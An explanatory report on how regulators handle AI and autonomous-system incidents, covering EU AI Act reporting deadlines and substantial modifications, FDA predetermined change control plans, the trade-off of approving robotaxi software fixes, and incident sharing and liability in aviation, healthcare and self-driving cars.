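Most duties in the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

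Article 72 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

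The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or probably did. The latest date depends on the harm:

| Serious incident | Latest report after the provider learns of it |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Anything else | 15 days |

A hiring program that illegally discriminates can therefore require a report even if it injures nobody. The definition excludes near misses, because the harm or breach must have actually happened.

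Article 73 also requires providers to inform the authorities before an investigation alters the system in a way that could hide the cause of the incident. Providers do not have to wait for permission. A sensible provider would also save a copy of the faulty version so that others can replay the incident.

Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets those requirements, after such a change. If a system keeps learning in service, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial.

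Suppose a hiring program marks down applicants who have taken parental leave, and the provider retrains it to stop. The provider probably did not plan this change, and it affects how well the program meets the Act's requirements on data and accuracy. The definition makes no exception for changes that improve compliance, so the provider may need a new assessment to correct the discrimination. The Act lets providers of hiring programs do the assessment themselves, so any delay would come more from testing and paperwork than from waiting for an official.

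The EU's AI Act leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle approval rules. Under UN Regulation No. 156, a manufacturer must check whether a software update affects the vehicle's approval and go back to the approval authority if it does. A robotaxi company may therefore need permission in Europe for an update it could release immediately in Texas.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. SB 53's definition of such an incident concentrates on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so the deleted production database in Bouke's audit would probably not qualify. Neither law requires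 developers to get approval before updating a model.

### Medical devices and changes agreed in advance

US rules for medical devices cover some near misses. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again, even if it harmed nobody the first time. The manufacturer usually has 30 days to report it. A similar rule for robotaxis would probably have covered a car that passed a school bus close to children.

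The FDA also controls many changes to a device after it goes on sale. To avoid reviewing each one, the agency can authorise a predetermined change control plan. The company submits the plan with its application to sell the device, and can later make the changes described there without applying again. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for these plans in 2022. The agency's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), divides a plan into three parts. For a hypothetical program that looks for collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays, they might look like this:

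| Part | Purpose | Contents in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | States exactly what the company may change | Retraining on images from new models of X-ray machine |
| Modification protocol | Sets out how the company will collect data, retrain, test and release the new version | 500 images from each new machine, each read by three radiologists; the program must find at least 92% of collapsed lungs on every machine |
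| Impact assessment | Weighs the benefits and risks of the changes | Retraining could make the program worse on older machines, so the company tests those too |

Suppose the program misses two collapsed lungs on images from a new portable machine. The company retrains it, and the new version finds 94% of collapsed lungs on images from the portable machine and at least 93% on images from all the others. The plan allows this change, so the company can release the new version. If the new version found 95% on the portable machine but only 90% on an older one, it would fail the test, and the company could not release it under the plan.

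Now suppose a hospital uses the program on a child and it misses a collapsed lung. The FDA authorised the program only for adults, so training it to read children's images is outside the plan, and the company needs a new authorisation for that. In the meantime, the company can warn hospitals not to use the program on children.

A plan like this works well for failures the company expects, such as poor results on a new machine. It helps less when an incident reveals a problem nobody foresaw, which is often when a repair is most urgent.

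### Whether a repair should wait for approval

Manufacturers worry that rules designed for physical parts are too slow for software. Waymo supports further discussion of recall procedures for driving software that companies can update over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. The worry is reasonable, because a fault keeps causing incidents while a regulator reviews the repair. But if a company can release any update it likes, a mistake in an untested update can reach every vehicle within days.

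As a rough test, waiting for approval is worthwhile if the review prevents more incidents than occur during the delay. Suppose a fault causes two incidents a week and a review of the repair takes eight weeks, so 16 incidents occur during the review. Suppose also that one update in 20 is faulty and that a faulty one causes 40 incidents before the company withdraws it. A review that catches every faulty update then prevents an average of 40 ÷ 20 = 2 incidents per update, far fewer than the 16 that occur during the delay.

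The answer changes if the company restricts the system during the review. If the restriction prevents 90% of the incidents, waiting leads to only 1.6 incidents, slightly fewer than the two the review prevents. The answer also changes for an ordinary release that adds features. Such a release doesn't fix an existing fault, so the review prevents two incidents and only delays the features.

These figures give regulators a stronger case for reviewing ordinary releases than urgent repairs. Waymo's school bus fault came from an ordinary release in August 2025, and the urgent repair was a hotfix. Delaying only the hotfix would have kept the faulty software on the road for longer. US medical device law already lets manufacturers make some safety changes before the FDA approves them, such as strengthening a warning on a high-risk device's label.

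The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every faulty update. Waymo's own engineers missed the August fault, and an outside reviewer might have missed it too unless they tested the new predictions around stopped school buses. A company can often get much of the same protection from a staged release. If it updates a tenth of the fleet first and finds the fault there, the update might cause four incidents instead of 40.

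Some researchers doubt that advance approval or advance planning is the right focus. In *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine* (2019), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that regulators should focus more on monitoring medical AI continuously and less on plans for future changes. This makes sense for learned systems, because retraining can cause failures in cases that nobody thought to list in a plan. But monitoring finds a fault only after it has reached patients, so it is a poor substitute for testing when one mistake could kill someone.

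### Passing lessons to other organisations

Another robotaxi company could read Waymo's recall report and check whether its own software prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over keeping out of the way. Much of what companies learn from incidents never becomes public in this form. NHTSA's crash order lets a company ask the agency to keep its written account of a crash confidential, although that account is often the part that would help other engineers most.

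People in aviation share such lessons through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and hazards, and NASA's analysts remove identifying details before adding the reports to a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration generally cannot use the reports to punish people. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and files a report within ten days can also usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

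NASA's confidential reporting system relies on people who know what went wrong and might otherwise keep quiet. A robotaxi has no driver to describe what happened, and the best evidence is in the company's logs. A similar system for robotaxis could still collect confidential reports from engineers and remote assistance staff who see warning signs.

Sharing incident data matters most when each organisation sees only a small part of the problem. Suppose 50 hospitals use the same program to read scans, and an update makes it miss one more cancer a year at each hospital. No single hospital is likely to notice, but their pooled data would show 50 more missed cancers a year.

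Carl Macrae, who studies safety at Nottingham University Business School, led a project on a similar problem with the Care Quality Commission, England's healthcare regulator. Nottingham University Business School's *Autonomous incidents* says the project aimed to define the "learning architecture" that healthcare needs, meaning the methods, roles and responsibilities for reporting and analysing failures. According to the University of York's *Autonomous incidents*, the team planned to build a hypothetical disaster, such as missed diagnoses across many patients, and identify the smaller events that might have given warning. Regulators, hospitals and developers would then simulate the investigation and work out what data each of them needed. Such an exercise can expose gaps before a real disaster, such as a hospital not knowing which software version analysed a scan, but it cannot show how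 organisations would behave when they face real blame.

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collect reports of AI failures from many industries. Both rely heavily on news reports, so they miss most failures that the press doesn't cover. They can show that a type of failure keeps happening, but engineers can rarely use them to diagnose a fault because news stories seldom include the software version, the inputs or the system's planned actions.

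There is limited evidence that reporting incidents leads to design changes. Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey reviewed 43 studies of incident reporting in healthcare in *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (2015). They found some evidence of Argyris's single-loop learning, such as changes to a clinical process, but little evidence of better outcomes for patients or of double-loop learning, which changes an organization's underlying assumptions. Macrae offers one explanation in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016), arguing that healthcare copied aviation's practice of collecting reports but gave too little attention to investigating them.

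By late 2024, NHTSA had used data from its order requiring companies to report car crashes in investigations involving six companies, according to Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*. This shows that reports can bring pressure on the company that files them, but not that other companies change their designs after reading them.

### Fear of blame and liability

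Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report mistakes confidentially and without punishment. Reports rose from 15 in the year before the new system to 980 in its first year, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). Controllers had probably been leaving many mistakes unreported. But the law also made reporting mandatory, so the protection from punishment may not explain the whole increase.

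Companies have reasons to withhold information from regulators. After a collision in October 2023, Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out that its car had dragged a woman. Staff had known this within hours, so a longer reporting deadline would not have helped. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, for which it paid a $500,000 fine.

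Honest reporting can also make a company look worse than its rivals. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes simply because it learns about more of them. Companies do not have to disclose their mileage or fleet size, so readers cannot calculate crash rates. By late 2024, Tesla had reported more than 1,500 crashes, mostly involving driver assistance systems. These included 40 of the 45 fatal crashes in NHTSA's data. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted by Engadget, pointed out that Tesla has more cars with these systems on the road and collects more real-time crash data than other companies. Tesla reportedly argued that the figures could mislead consumers, and President Trump's transition team recommended ending the requirement. Requiring companies to report mileage as well would answer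 much of Tesla's objection without ending crash reporting.

Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence reduces the legal risk of repairing a product after an incident, because someone who sues the company generally cannot use the repair to prove that the original product was defective. The rule does not protect the incident record, so an engineer who writes down exactly what went wrong may still be creating evidence for a lawsuit. A separate federal law bars people from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in claims for damages.

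Full immunity would let a company report a dangerous fault and keep operating without consequences. Aviation limits this risk by excluding accidents and crimes from the protection it gives people who report. Regulators of autonomous systems could similarly protect people who promptly report near misses, while still penalising companies that hide injuries or leave known faults in service.
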